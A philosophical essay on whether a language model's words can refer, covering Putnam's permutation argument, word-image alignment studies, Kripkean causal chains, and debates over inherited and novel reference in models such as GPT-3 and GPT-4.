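The philosopher Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, which he set out in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), is the main reason to doubt that relations among words can fix what the words refer to. Suppose that there are just three people, Ada, Ben and Cleo. Ada is the tallest and Cleo is the shortest. On the usual interpretation each name refers to its bearer, and "taller than" stands for this set of pairs:

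T = {(Ada, Ben), (Ada, Cleo), (Ben, Cleo)}

Now reassign the names, so that "Ada" refers to Ben, "Ben" refers to Cleo and "Cleo" refers to Ada. If nothing else changed, "Ben is taller than Cleo" would become false, because it would mean that Cleo is taller than Ada. So we also adjust the relation, by replacing each person in T with the person their name now refers to:

T* = {(Ben, Cleo), (Ben, Ada), (Cleo, Ada)}

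The sentences then come out as follows.

| Sentence | Pair on the usual reading | In T? | Pair on the new reading | In T*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada is taller than Ben | (Ada, Ben) | yes | (Ben, Cleo) | yes |
| Ben is taller than Cleo | (Ben, Cleo) | yes | (Cleo, Ada) | yes |
| Ada is taller than Cleo | (Ada, Cleo) | yes | (Ben, Ada) | yes |
| Cleo is taller than Ada | (Cleo, Ada) | no | (Ada, Ben) | no |

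Every name has a new referent, but every sentence has kept its truth value. "Somebody is taller than everybody else" is also true on both readings, because of Ada on the first and Ben on the second. The trick works for any number of things. Let π be any one-to-one reshuffling of them, let the name of x now refer to π(x), and turn each relation R into

R* = {(π(x), π(y)) : (x, y) is in R}

The pair (π(x), π(y)) is in R* exactly when (x, y) is in R, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value, and so does every sentence built from simple ones with words like "not", "and" and "every". Putnam's example reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" so that, in the actual world, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Under his reinterpretation, the sentence keeps its truth value in every possible world.

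The reshuffling changes neither the texts nor the vectors of any model trained on them. Everything a base model could learn about how words relate to each other is therefore equally compatible with "Ada" referring to Ada and with "Ada" referring to Ben.

T* isn't the relation of being taller, since it includes the pair (Ben, Ada) and Ada is taller than Ben. Anyone who can see the three people can point this out, but someone who has only the words can't use it to rule T* out. If she adds the sentence "The phrase 'taller than' applies to people of greater height", the reshuffling reinterprets those words too. Putnam called such additions "just more theory".

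The argument applies to people as much as to language models, because the relations among a person's thoughts don't determine what those thoughts are about either. Hardly anyone believes that "cat" might refer to cherries, so most philosophers conclude that something besides these relations must help determine reference. For people, the obvious candidate is their causal contact with cats.

### Does a richer structure leave fewer choices?

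English has many thousands of words with asymmetrical connections, far more structure than three people and one relation, so one might expect hardly any reassignment to fit. Richer and less symmetrical structure does remove alternatives, provided that the relations in the world are fixed beforehand. If "taller than" has to mean *taller than*, only the usual assignment works, because the name at the top of the order must go to the tallest person. If the only relation were "is a sibling of" and all three people were siblings, any swap would work.

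Putnam doesn't grant that, and adding more words would not force him to, because the reshuffling can adjust a thousand relations as easily as one. The mathematician Max Newman had made a similar point against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If we know only that some relation gives a group of things a certain structure, we know little more than how many things there are. The philosopher David Lewis later suggested that some relations are more natural than others and that words refer to the natural ones where possible, which would favor height over T*. He may be right, but the naturalness of height is a fact about the world, not about how English words relate to each other.

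The reply can be tested when the second structure comes from another source, such as a collection of images. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues tried to match words with images using only the similarities among the words and the similarities among the images. Ten classes allow 3,628,800 possible matchings. Where the researchers could check all of them, they matched up to 100% of the classes correctly. A classifier built on a faster method scored 51.1% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. Aho and colleagues gave a simulated learner some known links between words and images, then two new words and two new images. The learner chose the right matching about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83. So the structure of real words and images is asymmetrical enough to rule out many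 wrong matchings, at least for small sets of concepts.

### Turning the compass

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, asked how many of a model's words would become linked to things once someone had linked a few of them. They tested five text-only models, the largest being GPT-3. In the compass task, the prompt contained grids of 0s with a single 1, each labelled with the direction of the 1. The examples might cover north and east, and the model then had to name south and west. In the colour task, the prompt paired colour names with RGB codes, which specify a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue. After sixty examples, many of them shades of red, the model had to name shades of blue.

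GPT-3 might have memorised such pairs from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick also built rotated worlds. In a compass turned by 90 degrees, the examples might label east as "north" and south as "east", so the correct label for west is "south". The rotation preserves the relations among the directions, but each name now applies to a different direction. In a third version, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on concepts missing from the examples.

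| Concepts | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial terms (left, up and so on) | 64% | 65% | 21% |
| Compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |

The scoring was generous, since a model got credit if the right answer, or a part of it such as "red" for "deep tuscan red", appeared in any of its three most probable answers. The smaller models did much worse. The second largest scored 19% on colours in the original world and 16% in the random one. Even so, *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that memorised pairs can't easily explain GPT-3's results in the rotated worlds. GPT-3 seems to have learned from text how the names relate to each other, so that a few examples could show where the rest belonged.

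But the examples put it into the wrong position just as easily, roughly as one would expect from the permutation argument. The relations among the names stayed the same, and the examples determined what the names applied to. This isn't conclusive, because GPT-3 might have stored the correct RGB codes but followed the prompt instead. Patel and Pavlick note that if someone points east and calls it north, a person lost in the woods will also infer that west is south. Since the grids and codes were themselves text, Harnad could object that the model had only connected symbols to more symbols.

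Text can also carry information about how colours look. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) used the names people had given to 330 colour chips to compare colour terms in three text-trained models with a colour space where the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the distances in the models closely mirrored the perceptual ones. It also recovered roughly the same layout from the colours that appear together in photographs.

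### Where text and images agree

Huh and colleagues propose that as models improve, those that process text and those that process images converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They support this with an argument about an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one sentence and exactly one picture. Two sentences then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding pictures. Some training methods make the similarity between two vectors follow this quantity, up to a constant:

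PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

It measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. Because the probabilities are the same for sentences and pictures, the similarities should be too. Huh and colleagues admit that real sentences and pictures don't pair up so neatly. For example, it is hard to say what picture would convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

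Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real models using Wikipedia images with captions. For each caption, they found the ten closest captions in a language model, and for the matching image, the ten closest images in a vision model. They counted how many caption-image pairs appeared on both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the best score was 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong or weak agreement.

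*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to think that vision and language models share rather little structure. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so two models could agree on a neighbour because nothing closer was available. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items, agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of models that handled the same medium still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Given a photograph of a car, a vision model might find another car in the same pose, while a language model given the caption finds the same make of car in any pose. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, so the models do share broad categories. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports an alignment score of 0.184 for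 a small text model trained on the texts of 940 million web images, against 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters, but the match is still far from complete. Such shared structure might separate cars from birds without settling which of two similar cars a caption describes.

The match is much closer when both sides are text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between the vectors of two encoders, which are models that turn a passage into a single vector. They did this without training it on the same passage in both forms. Instead, they trained it to make translated vectors resemble genuine ones from the second encoder, and to return a vector to where it started when translated there and back. In tests on batches of 8,192 passages, the vector closest to the translation belonged to the right passage more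 than 90% of the time for 18 of 20 encoder pairs. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several training runs, and results on medical records were uneven, with one pair scoring only 1%.

This is good evidence for the structuralist idea that a text's position among other texts can identify it. But it connects text only with other text, so someone could match a Chinese dictionary to a Hungarian one this way without learning which entries in either are about horses.

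Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, did connect a text-only model to one that processes images. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's internal states that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then found a rotation that roughly maps these directions from a text-only Llama model to Qwen3-VL, which processes both text and images. When they added the rotated difference between "elephant" and "dog" to Qwen3-VL's states for a photograph of a dog, its answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". A similar rotation worked with image classifiers that had never processed text. So the shared structure affects what the models do. However, Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation to Qwen3-VL using 1,446 words that they had already matched between the two models. Like Patel and Pavlick's examples, those words served as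 anchors that determined where the rotation placed "elephant".

### What a match leaves out

Even a perfect match between words and images would only connect one set of vectors with another. The vision model's vectors must already be about dogs before they can help make the word "dog" about dogs, and a match doesn't establish that one thing is about another. A child might draw an imaginary island that happens to match a real island in the Pacific, bay for bay. A sailor could navigate by the drawing, but it is not a drawing of that island, because the island had no influence on it.

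The match between text and images isn't a coincidence of this kind. Ramidi and Scharp's representational alignment hypothesis is only that vectors from different languages and media share a common structure. They reject the idea that this structure captures the fundamental nature of reality, partly because "dragon" has much the same neighbours in English and Portuguese even though dragons don't exist. They also warn that some of the agreement may come from the methods that produce the vectors, or from cameras and microphones designed around human senses.

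Ramidi and Scharp explain the rest causally. Mountains and trails occur together in people's experience, so people write the words together and photograph the things together. Ramidi and Scharp hold that words are about the things that played the right part in producing them, and that grounding requires only the right patterns "caused in the right way". Without the causal condition, nothing would rule out reading "Ada" as referring to Ben. Floridi and colleagues describe much the same causal chain, but deny that it solves the grounding problem for language models. The two sides disagree about whether a word that has reached a model through this chain still refers to what it referred to when people wrote it.

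## Do a model's words inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text?

People who knew Giuseppe Peano wrote about him, other people read this and wrote more, and some of this text ended up in language models' training data. When a model produces the name "Peano", a causal path runs from the name back to the man. Externalists think such a path can settle what a word refers to, even if the speaker knows nothing about the path. They defend this view with imaginary cases about people, most of which predate language models by decades.

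### Gödel, Schmidt and a baby called Feynman

The only thing many people know about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Descriptivists hold that a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it, so for these people "Gödel" should refer to whoever found the proof. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt had found it, and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript and taken the credit. Descriptivists would then have to say that these people had been talking about Schmidt. But it seems they would have been talking about Gödel, and crediting him with something he didn't do.

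In Kripke's alternative, a baby's parents name him Richard Feynman and mention him to friends, who mention him to others, so the name passes along a chain of speakers. Somebody far down the chain can refer to Feynman even if he knows only that Feynman was a famous physicist and would have trouble telling him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist. Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, divides the theory into two parts. Someone first fixes the name's reference, either in the presence of the thing or by describing it, and other speakers then pass the name on.

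Kripke held that to join the chain, someone who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he got it from. Hearing the name is not enough, because someone who hears of Napoleon might give the name to his pet aardvark. A causal path would then lead from the emperor to the aardvark's name, but the name would refer to the aardvark. Much of the dispute about language models is about this requirement.

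### Water, elms and ants

Putnam argued in 1975 that words like "water" work in a similar way. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet that looks just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both believe the same things about the liquid they call "water". But the word refers to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids people on each planet have been using it for. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that when chemists worked out the formula, they discovered what water was and did not change the meaning of the word.

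Putnam also observed that many people cannot tell elms from beeches. If such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has made a mistake, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. Part of Putnam's explanation was that ordinary speakers defer to experts, using the word for whatever tree the experts use it for.

The example of the ants at the picnic also comes from Putnam. In his 1981 version, an ant crawls through the sand and its trail happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam argued that the trail doesn't depict Churchill, because the ant has no connection to him. Mandelkern and Linzen replaced the caricature with the sentence about Peano.

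### One false sentence about Peano

Luke, the student who texts that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, knows even less than Kripke's speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen suppose that he has just learned of Peano from a one-sentence article that credits Peano with Gödel's proof. Everything of substance he believes about Peano is therefore false, and his description of Peano would fit Gödel. Still, his message is a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel.

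A descriptivist could look for a simpler description that Luke gets right, such as "the man whose contemporaries called him Peano". Mandelkern and Linzen, borrowing from Kripke, reply that Luke would still be referring to Peano even if the contemporaries of Peano and Gödel had called both men "Georg Kreisel" and the names "Peano" and "Gödel" had only come later. They regard the descriptivist picture as refuted, but that is too strong, since Koch notes that some philosophers still defend revised versions of it.

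Now suppose that developers train a language model on the same article, and the model produces the same false sentence. Those who argue that reference cannot come from form point out that the model received only a string of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that people had used "Peano" to refer to Peano long before the article's author wrote it down, and that this history can fix the referent even for someone who has no access to it. Luke still refers to Peano, although he wrongly believes that the history leads back to the discoverer of incompleteness.

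The same answer deals with Putnam's reshuffled names, at least for people, because nobody ever gave Ben the name "Ada".

Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that the argument from form fails. They say they have no decisive argument that a model's words do refer, and they leave open whether the path from Peano to the model's output is of the right kind.

### Who belongs to the speech community?

A word can easily have a causal path back to Peano. If someone photocopies Luke's article, the name on the copy traces back to Peano and refers to him, because the article's author used it to refer to him and the photocopy reproduces the author's words. But a model often produces sentences that nobody has written before, and these have no earlier author whose reference they could reproduce. For the name to refer to Peano in such a sentence, either the model itself must count as continuing the practice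 of using the name, or something else must connect the sentence to him.

In the preprint of their article, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano depends on whether the model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name traces back to him. As evidence that it might belong, they point out that chatbots converse much as other members do. This is weak evidence by itself. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, imagine a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. It might be as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. Baggio and Murphy intend this as an objection, but an externalist can agree that the ant-trained model's words refer to nobody, because the trails have no history of use. So fluency could at most show that a model with the right history has joined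 the community.

Mandelkern and Linzen support their view with another imaginary case. Izzy has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends messages in response to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to use it and one day writes "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that he had joined the speech community and could refer to Peano. The case is good evidence that reference doesn't require seeing or touching things. It helps less with whether reference requires intentions, since Izzy is human and presumably has them.

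Putnam himself doubted that a machine could acquire reference this way. In *Reason, Truth and History*, he discussed a computer that talks convincingly about apples but has no sense organs. He granted that apples had affected it indirectly, through programmers who had seen some, but he thought the connection was too weak, partly because the machine would carry on in the same way if apples ceased to exist. A language model without tools would carry on too. But Luke's use of "Peano" is also unaffected by whether Peano still exists (he died in 1932), and Izzy would keep writing about apples until someone told him they were gone.

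Perhaps members of a linguistic community must also draw the usual inferences from its words. Someone who can't recognise an elm still knows that an elm is a tree. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this may be necessary, though Twin Earth shows that it isn't sufficient, because people on both planets draw the same inferences from "water" but refer to different substances. They don't expect this requirement to exclude language models, since models learn connections between words better than anything else. They were probably right, and the requirement looks even less likely to exclude the models of 2026.

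It is harder to tell whether models have the intentions that reference may require. Luke intends to say something true, so in one sense he intends "Peano" to refer to whoever proved incompleteness, yet he still refers to Peano. Reference therefore can't depend on intentions based on a speaker's beliefs about the referent. Nor can it depend on explicit thoughts about one's speech community, because hardly anyone has them while talking. The remaining candidate is an implicit intention to use the word as the community does. Whether a model could have this intention depends on whether having it requires consciousness, goals of one's own or a representation of oneself. Mandelkern and Linzen warn against holding models to a higher standard than young children.

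### Which kiwi?

The case for requiring intentions is stronger when a word is ambiguous. If a model produces "Kim won't eat the kiwi", "kiwi" could refer to the fruit or the bird. We would ask a human speaker which she meant. Mandelkern and Linzen think that the surrounding text can usually settle the question. The model's internal states can also settle it, because in BERT, an early language model, the vectors for an ambiguous word fall into separate clusters for its different senses.

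Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that context cannot determine which meaning an ambiguous word has. In one of their cases, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to be talking about sports equipment, which would make her statement true. But most people would say her statement was false, so her intention must have determined what "bat" meant, even though all the evidence available to her listeners pointed to the other meaning.

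They allow one exception. If Sita overhears the sentence without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant, she can still report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, and her word then means whatever the speaker meant. Sita defers to one speaker, whereas a language model that deferred in the same way would be deferring to countless uses of "bat" in its training text, in both senses, which would leave open which kind of bat its own word meant.

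The case shows that context doesn't always settle what a word refers to, and that something in whoever produces the word also matters. It doesn't show that this has to be an intention. If a model's internal state while producing "kiwi" lay firmly in the bird cluster, that state might settle the reference as Sita's thought about the animal does, even where a reader would guess fruit. We would still need to explain why the cluster has anything to do with birds. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject this proposal anyway, because they hold that intentions determine the meaning of every expression, ambiguous or not. They argue that sounds and marks have no meaning by themselves, and that a speaker's intention settles even which language's conventions apply, such as whether "boot" means the luggage compartment of a car, as in British English, or footwear, as in Canadian English.

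### Training in place of intention

Koch thinks that a model's words can refer even if the model has no mental states. He asks what each link in Kripke's chain requires, and treats acquiring a name separately from using it later.

| Stage | What a person needs | What a model has, according to Koch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the reference | The thing itself to point to, or a description of it | Nothing to point to, though it could use a description |
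| Picking up the name | An intention to use it for whatever others use it for | Training that makes it use words as people used them in its training text |
| Using the name later | No intention to use it for something else | No intentions at all |

Koch's argument depends on the middle row. In Koch's view, Kripke required speakers to intend to keep a word's existing reference only to exclude cases like the aardvark, where someone knowingly departs from the existing use. People need this intention because they are free to use the word differently. Developers build a language model to continue the use in its training text, and Koch concludes that this preserves reference just as well.

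If he is right, the argument covers far more than names. Kripke thought people could introduce "gold" as the name of whatever substance nearly all the samples in a certain set are made of, and then pass the word on like a name. Later speakers can refer to gold without knowing its chemistry, and a model could too. Koch extends this to social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard", a position in basketball.

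Koch also considers a rival version of the causal theory by the philosopher Gareth Evans. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding. Evans therefore held that a name refers to the main source of the information speakers associate with it. Koch suggests, as a rough sketch, that a model's stored statistics about the words around a name could count as such information. The name would then refer to the main source of what the human writers believed.

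Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts that models use words, as Koch put it, in "just the same way" as the people they learned from. People point at red beach balls, apologise and warn, but a text-only model cannot perceive a beach ball. Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that he was describing what developers design models to do, not how models do it, and that someone who cannot apologise can still refer to people by name. Koch's reply seems right. Green's other objection is more serious. If a speaker said "Obama" several times and then told us she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would doubt that she had been talking about the former president. So the lack of a contrary intention may not be enough for a later use of a name to refer.

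Green reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He thinks anyone who produces a sentence with sensitivity to its grammar has used real words, which carry their ordinary meaning even if the speaker doesn't know it. Someone who knows no Swahili can meet this condition when saying "Mbwa anabweka" ("the dog barks"), but dust that settles into the shape of those words can't. Koch objects that grammar can't connect a name to its bearer. If he made up the name "Buguhajorishka" and someone happened to have that name, he would not have referred to that person. Green also needs to explain why a model's string is an English word and not a lookalike. The obvious explanation is where the model got the string, which again relies on causal history.

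Koch's argument has a gap where he claims that cases like the aardvark cannot occur in a language model. A user can ask for a story about an aardvark called Napoleon, and the name in the story will not refer to the emperor. Koch could reply that the model has picked up this use from the user, since he allows that a chatbot can borrow a name within a conversation. But then two chains lead to the same output, one from the emperor and one from the prompt, and saying that training preserves existing uses doesn't settle which one determines what the name refers to. Rhee (2026) raises a similar problem in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Rhee accepts that words can inherit reference, but observes that a historical chain doesn't explain how a model selects what is relevant in context, for instance when it distinguishes Paris, France from Paris, Texas. Names that a model makes up are even harder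 for Koch to explain, because they have no earlier use to preserve.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication, but allows that the model's outputs can be meaningful and true or false.

### Chatbots and bare language models

Koch says that a model picks up its names mainly while learning to predict text. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that a system trained only for this could not have the concepts that human words express, but that a chatbot could. His example is a medical chatbot that asks users about their symptoms and recommends what to do. To do this well, it has to keep track of whether the user has a rash. A bare language model such as GPT-3 only has to keep track of which words are likely to come next. If it correctly answers that Richard I was king before John, it may represent only that sentences linking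 the kings in this way are common, and nothing about the kings themselves. Butlin uses externalism to explain how the chatbot could share the human concept of a rash without having seen or felt one.

The contrast is useful, but few of the models people use today are bare language models in Butlin's sense, because developers have fine-tuned most of them. Fine-tuning does not automatically help. If people only rate how pleasant an answer sounds, it is unclear why this should give the model the job of keeping track of rashes. Butlin also asks whether the system has a concept, while Koch asks whether a word refers, so both could be right about a base model. Its word "rash" might refer to rashes without the model having a concept of a rash.

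### Why water and not oxygen?

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) denies that a word's history explains its reference. He starts from the theory that every explanation answers a question of the form "Why this rather than that?" His example is paresis, a disease that occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. If John has paresis and José doesn't, we can explain the difference by saying that John had untreated syphilis and José didn't. The explanation works because it names something present in one case and absent in the other.

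By this standard, history explains why "water" on Earth refers to H2O rather than XYZ, which Earth's speakers have never come across, but not why it refers to H2O rather than oxygen. Every sample of water that anyone has named, drunk or written about contained oxygen, so the history of the word involves both.

Ostertag considers repairs to the simple version of externalism, such as the proposal that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who supposedly use "water" only for pure samples of H2O. But chemists also ask for a glass of water, so speakers would have to defer only to their scientific usage. Even that usage varies, because a chemist who wants a warm water bath accepts a mix of isotopes that would ruin a more sensitive experiment. To explain how speakers defer to the right uses, an externalist would probably need the beliefs and abilities that the simple version was supposed to do without.

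This is a real problem, and it affects names too. Peano's beard was present wherever he was, yet "Peano" does not refer to the beard. However, the problem concerns how people first fixed a word's reference, which a model doesn't have to do again. If early speakers' intentions or interests made "water" refer to the liquid and not the oxygen in it, Luke can pick up the word without settling that question himself, and the oxygen problem gives no reason why a model could not. The contrast between water and oxygen therefore refutes the view that history alone grounds reference, but not the view that a model can inherit reference. Ostertag calls the first view "naïve externalism" and admits that Mandelkern and Linzen never explicitly endorse it.

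On Kripke's account, each speaker who passes on a name must intend to preserve its reference, so the process is not merely causal. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents a model's words from referring if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deferring to earlier users. He doubts that either condition holds, while Koch thinks that training can take the place of the intention.

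### Do words refer at all?

Baggio and Murphy first object that the argument does not cover all words. A chain can lead back to Peano or to water, but it is hard to say what the chain for "democracy" would lead back to. "Here" and "us" depend on who is speaking and where, and it is unclear where a language model is. This is a fair correction, because Mandelkern and Linzen write about "words" in general but all their main examples are names and words for natural kinds.

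Baggio and Murphy's second objection is to externalism itself. As internalists, they hold that a word works like an instruction to the speaker's cognitive systems, and that people understand each other because their individual languages overlap, not because their words are tied to things outside. On this view, Luke's sentence is false according to our own internal models of the world. They follow the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1950 that people, not words, refer. They also point out that the software behind GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and they doubt that such fragments have a history of use. The splitting is a poor reason for doubt, because names in a printed book have referents even though the letters that spell them do not.

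If internalism is correct, Mandelkern and Linzen's argument fails, but so does the idea that Luke's word is tied directly to Peano while a model's is not. Baggio and Murphy therefore need another way to distinguish people from models, and they claim that people have the mental structures needed to refer to things and language models lack them. This claim is about what goes on inside the models, so showing that externalism is false can't establish it.

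They also want to be able to call a model's statements true or false. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, they want to say that this is wrong, not just that some reader has interpreted it as wrong. They suggest that a model's text can be about Peano, or about electrons, without the model or its words referring to them. For anyone checking a biography of Peano, this gives much the same result as Mandelkern and Linzen's view.

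## What do a model's newly coined names refer to?

A model can use the name "Peano" because people used it first. But a model can also make up a name, which has no earlier use to inherit its reference from. Made-up names are a problem for the view that language models only pass on what people have written.

### Printing presses and markets

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued for years that language models are a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues deny that the models are intelligent agents and describe them as a new way for people to use information that others have accumulated. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the chatbot's answers.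 Two of the four, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, repeated in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that it is a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call their version of this view bibliotechnism. It explicitly includes the claim that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", her word has what Lederman and Mahowald call basic meaning, which by definition only beings with beliefs, desires and intentions can give to a word. The same name in a printed copy of the biography has derivative meaning, because it refers to the poet only thanks to what the biographer wrote. If bibliotechnism is true, a language model's text can have at most derivative meaning.

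Farrell and colleagues' own comparisons are looser than this, since they also liken models to markets. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, but it is not a copy of anything. So a technology can produce something new without being an agent, but it is less obvious that it can produce a new case of reference.

### From a photocopier to a new sentence

Lederman and Mahowald start with a machine that only copies, in order to show how a model's new sentences could still have derivative meaning. A photocopied name keeps its referent, as with Luke's article, and they add that this holds even if a page blows into a faulty photocopier and nobody meant to copy it. A statistical model that picks each word based on the previous 999 words works in much the same way. A passage that long usually occurs only once in its data, so the model reproduces the word that came next.

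A model at the other extreme draws single words at random from its data. Each word is a copy and refers to whatever the original referred to. But if the model happens to output "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald don't count the string as a meaningful sentence, because the words came together by accident and lack the "glue" that binds words into a whole. Koch takes the same view of "Kripke was a philosopher" when a random letter generator happens to produce it.

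A two-word model, which picks each word based only on the one before it, is closer to the borderline. It might produce "Shakespeare wrote plays" because "wrote" often follows "Shakespeare" and "plays" often follows "wrote". Only the verb connects "plays" to "Shakespeare". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model's short phrases may be meaningful, but its longer sentences probably aren't.

They then imagine a program that replaces every name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might output "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is meaningful, even though it is false and perhaps nobody has ever thought it. The new name comes from one human text and the structure of the sentence from another, and the program reliably preserves that structure. So a new sentence can inherit its meaning through two causal paths, one for its words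 and one for whatever binds them together.

Grammar alone can't be what binds them, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald propose intelligibility instead. A string is intelligible in English if it is possible for someone to understand it in line with the conventions of English. Wind-blown sand can meet this condition by luck, so they also require the model to be causally sensitive to intelligibility, which means roughly that its output is intelligible because its training text was. Their rough test has two parts:

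1. If the model's training text is intelligible, does the model reliably produce intelligible text?
2. If its training text is gibberish, does it reliably produce gibberish?

Large language models seem to pass both parts, while the single-word model fails the first. A false sentence such as "Shakespeare was born in 2023" can inherit its meaning just as a sentence with the right date can.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks new sentences from a system without intentions must be meaningless. It also explains why next-token prediction doesn't rule out meaning, since a photocopier responds only to ink and its copies are still meaningful. But the fact that a model's sentence is intelligible isn't enough to determine whether "kiwi" in that sentence refers to a fruit or a bird.

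### Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. They would then try to guess the person, whom GPT-4 was never to reveal. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy and played a critical role in the Revolution. It said Starlight then grew paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre. But it can't have inherited this reference the way "Peano" does, because Lederman and Mahowald count the task as a success only if nobody in the training data used the name for Robespierre.

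They call this the novel reference problem. A bibliotechnist could reply that the model drew on text about Robespierre and replaced his name with the new one. Hospital software does something similar when it replaces patients' names with codes, and "Patient 7" on the printout still refers to the patient. If GPT-4 did the same, "Marion Starlight" would still get its reference from human text, through the name "Robespierre".

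Lederman and Mahowald's harder case blocks this reply. Suppose a model makes a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and then describes the picture using those names. The parts did not exist until the model drew them, so they had no older names. Lederman and Mahowald didn't report running this task, but assumed that models could do it. In the published article, they call it "solidly within [models'] capabilities", while in the preprint they say that the rest of the argument assumes success and that failure would be interesting too. The assumption looks safe today, since chatbots routinely draw labelled diagrams and answer questions about them.

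A later experiment, *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), comes close to this case. It introduced made-up names to image-processing models and checked when the models would use them. They used the new names most for unfamiliar objects and least for familiar ones, for which GPT-4o Mini in particular preferred the ordinary word. Most models that had adopted a name kept using it as the object was altered, though less often the more it changed. So a model can pick up a name from its prompt and apply it to something new. But the researchers supplied these names, so a bibliotechnist can trace them back to people in the usual way.

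### Whose intention could it be?

On Kripke's theory, someone who introduces a name must intend to refer to something with it. If the model has no intentions, perhaps a person supplied the intention. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates: the people who rated the model's answers, the people who built it, the person who wrote the prompt, and the reader.

Some philosophers think that human ratings during fine-tuning are what connect a model's words to the world. Lederman and Mahowald object that base models also produce apparently meaningful text, and they conjecture that base models could do the naming tasks well enough. The objection isn't decisive, because a defender of this view can deny that a base model's made-up names refer. A worse problem for the view is that a rater's general preference for helpful and honest answers does not settle whether "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre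 or to somebody else.

The makers' intentions look like a more promising source of reference. A very precise thermometer may display a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the display still stands for that temperature because the makers intended its numbers to be read that way. Perhaps GPT-4's makers had a similarly general intention about names. Lederman and Mahowald imagine two teams that build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are. Concluding that only the chatbot's made-up names refer is less odd than they suggest, because meaning that depends on people can vary with what those people want from a machine, as it did for Dennett and Haugeland's drinks machine in Panama.

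Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give a better reason to doubt that the makers' intentions are enough. Designers of older software that turned weather data into written forecasts worked out how each piece of data would become words, which nobody does for a chatbot. The thermometer's makers know which physical state goes with which number, but GPT-4's makers have no such scheme for matching its names to people.

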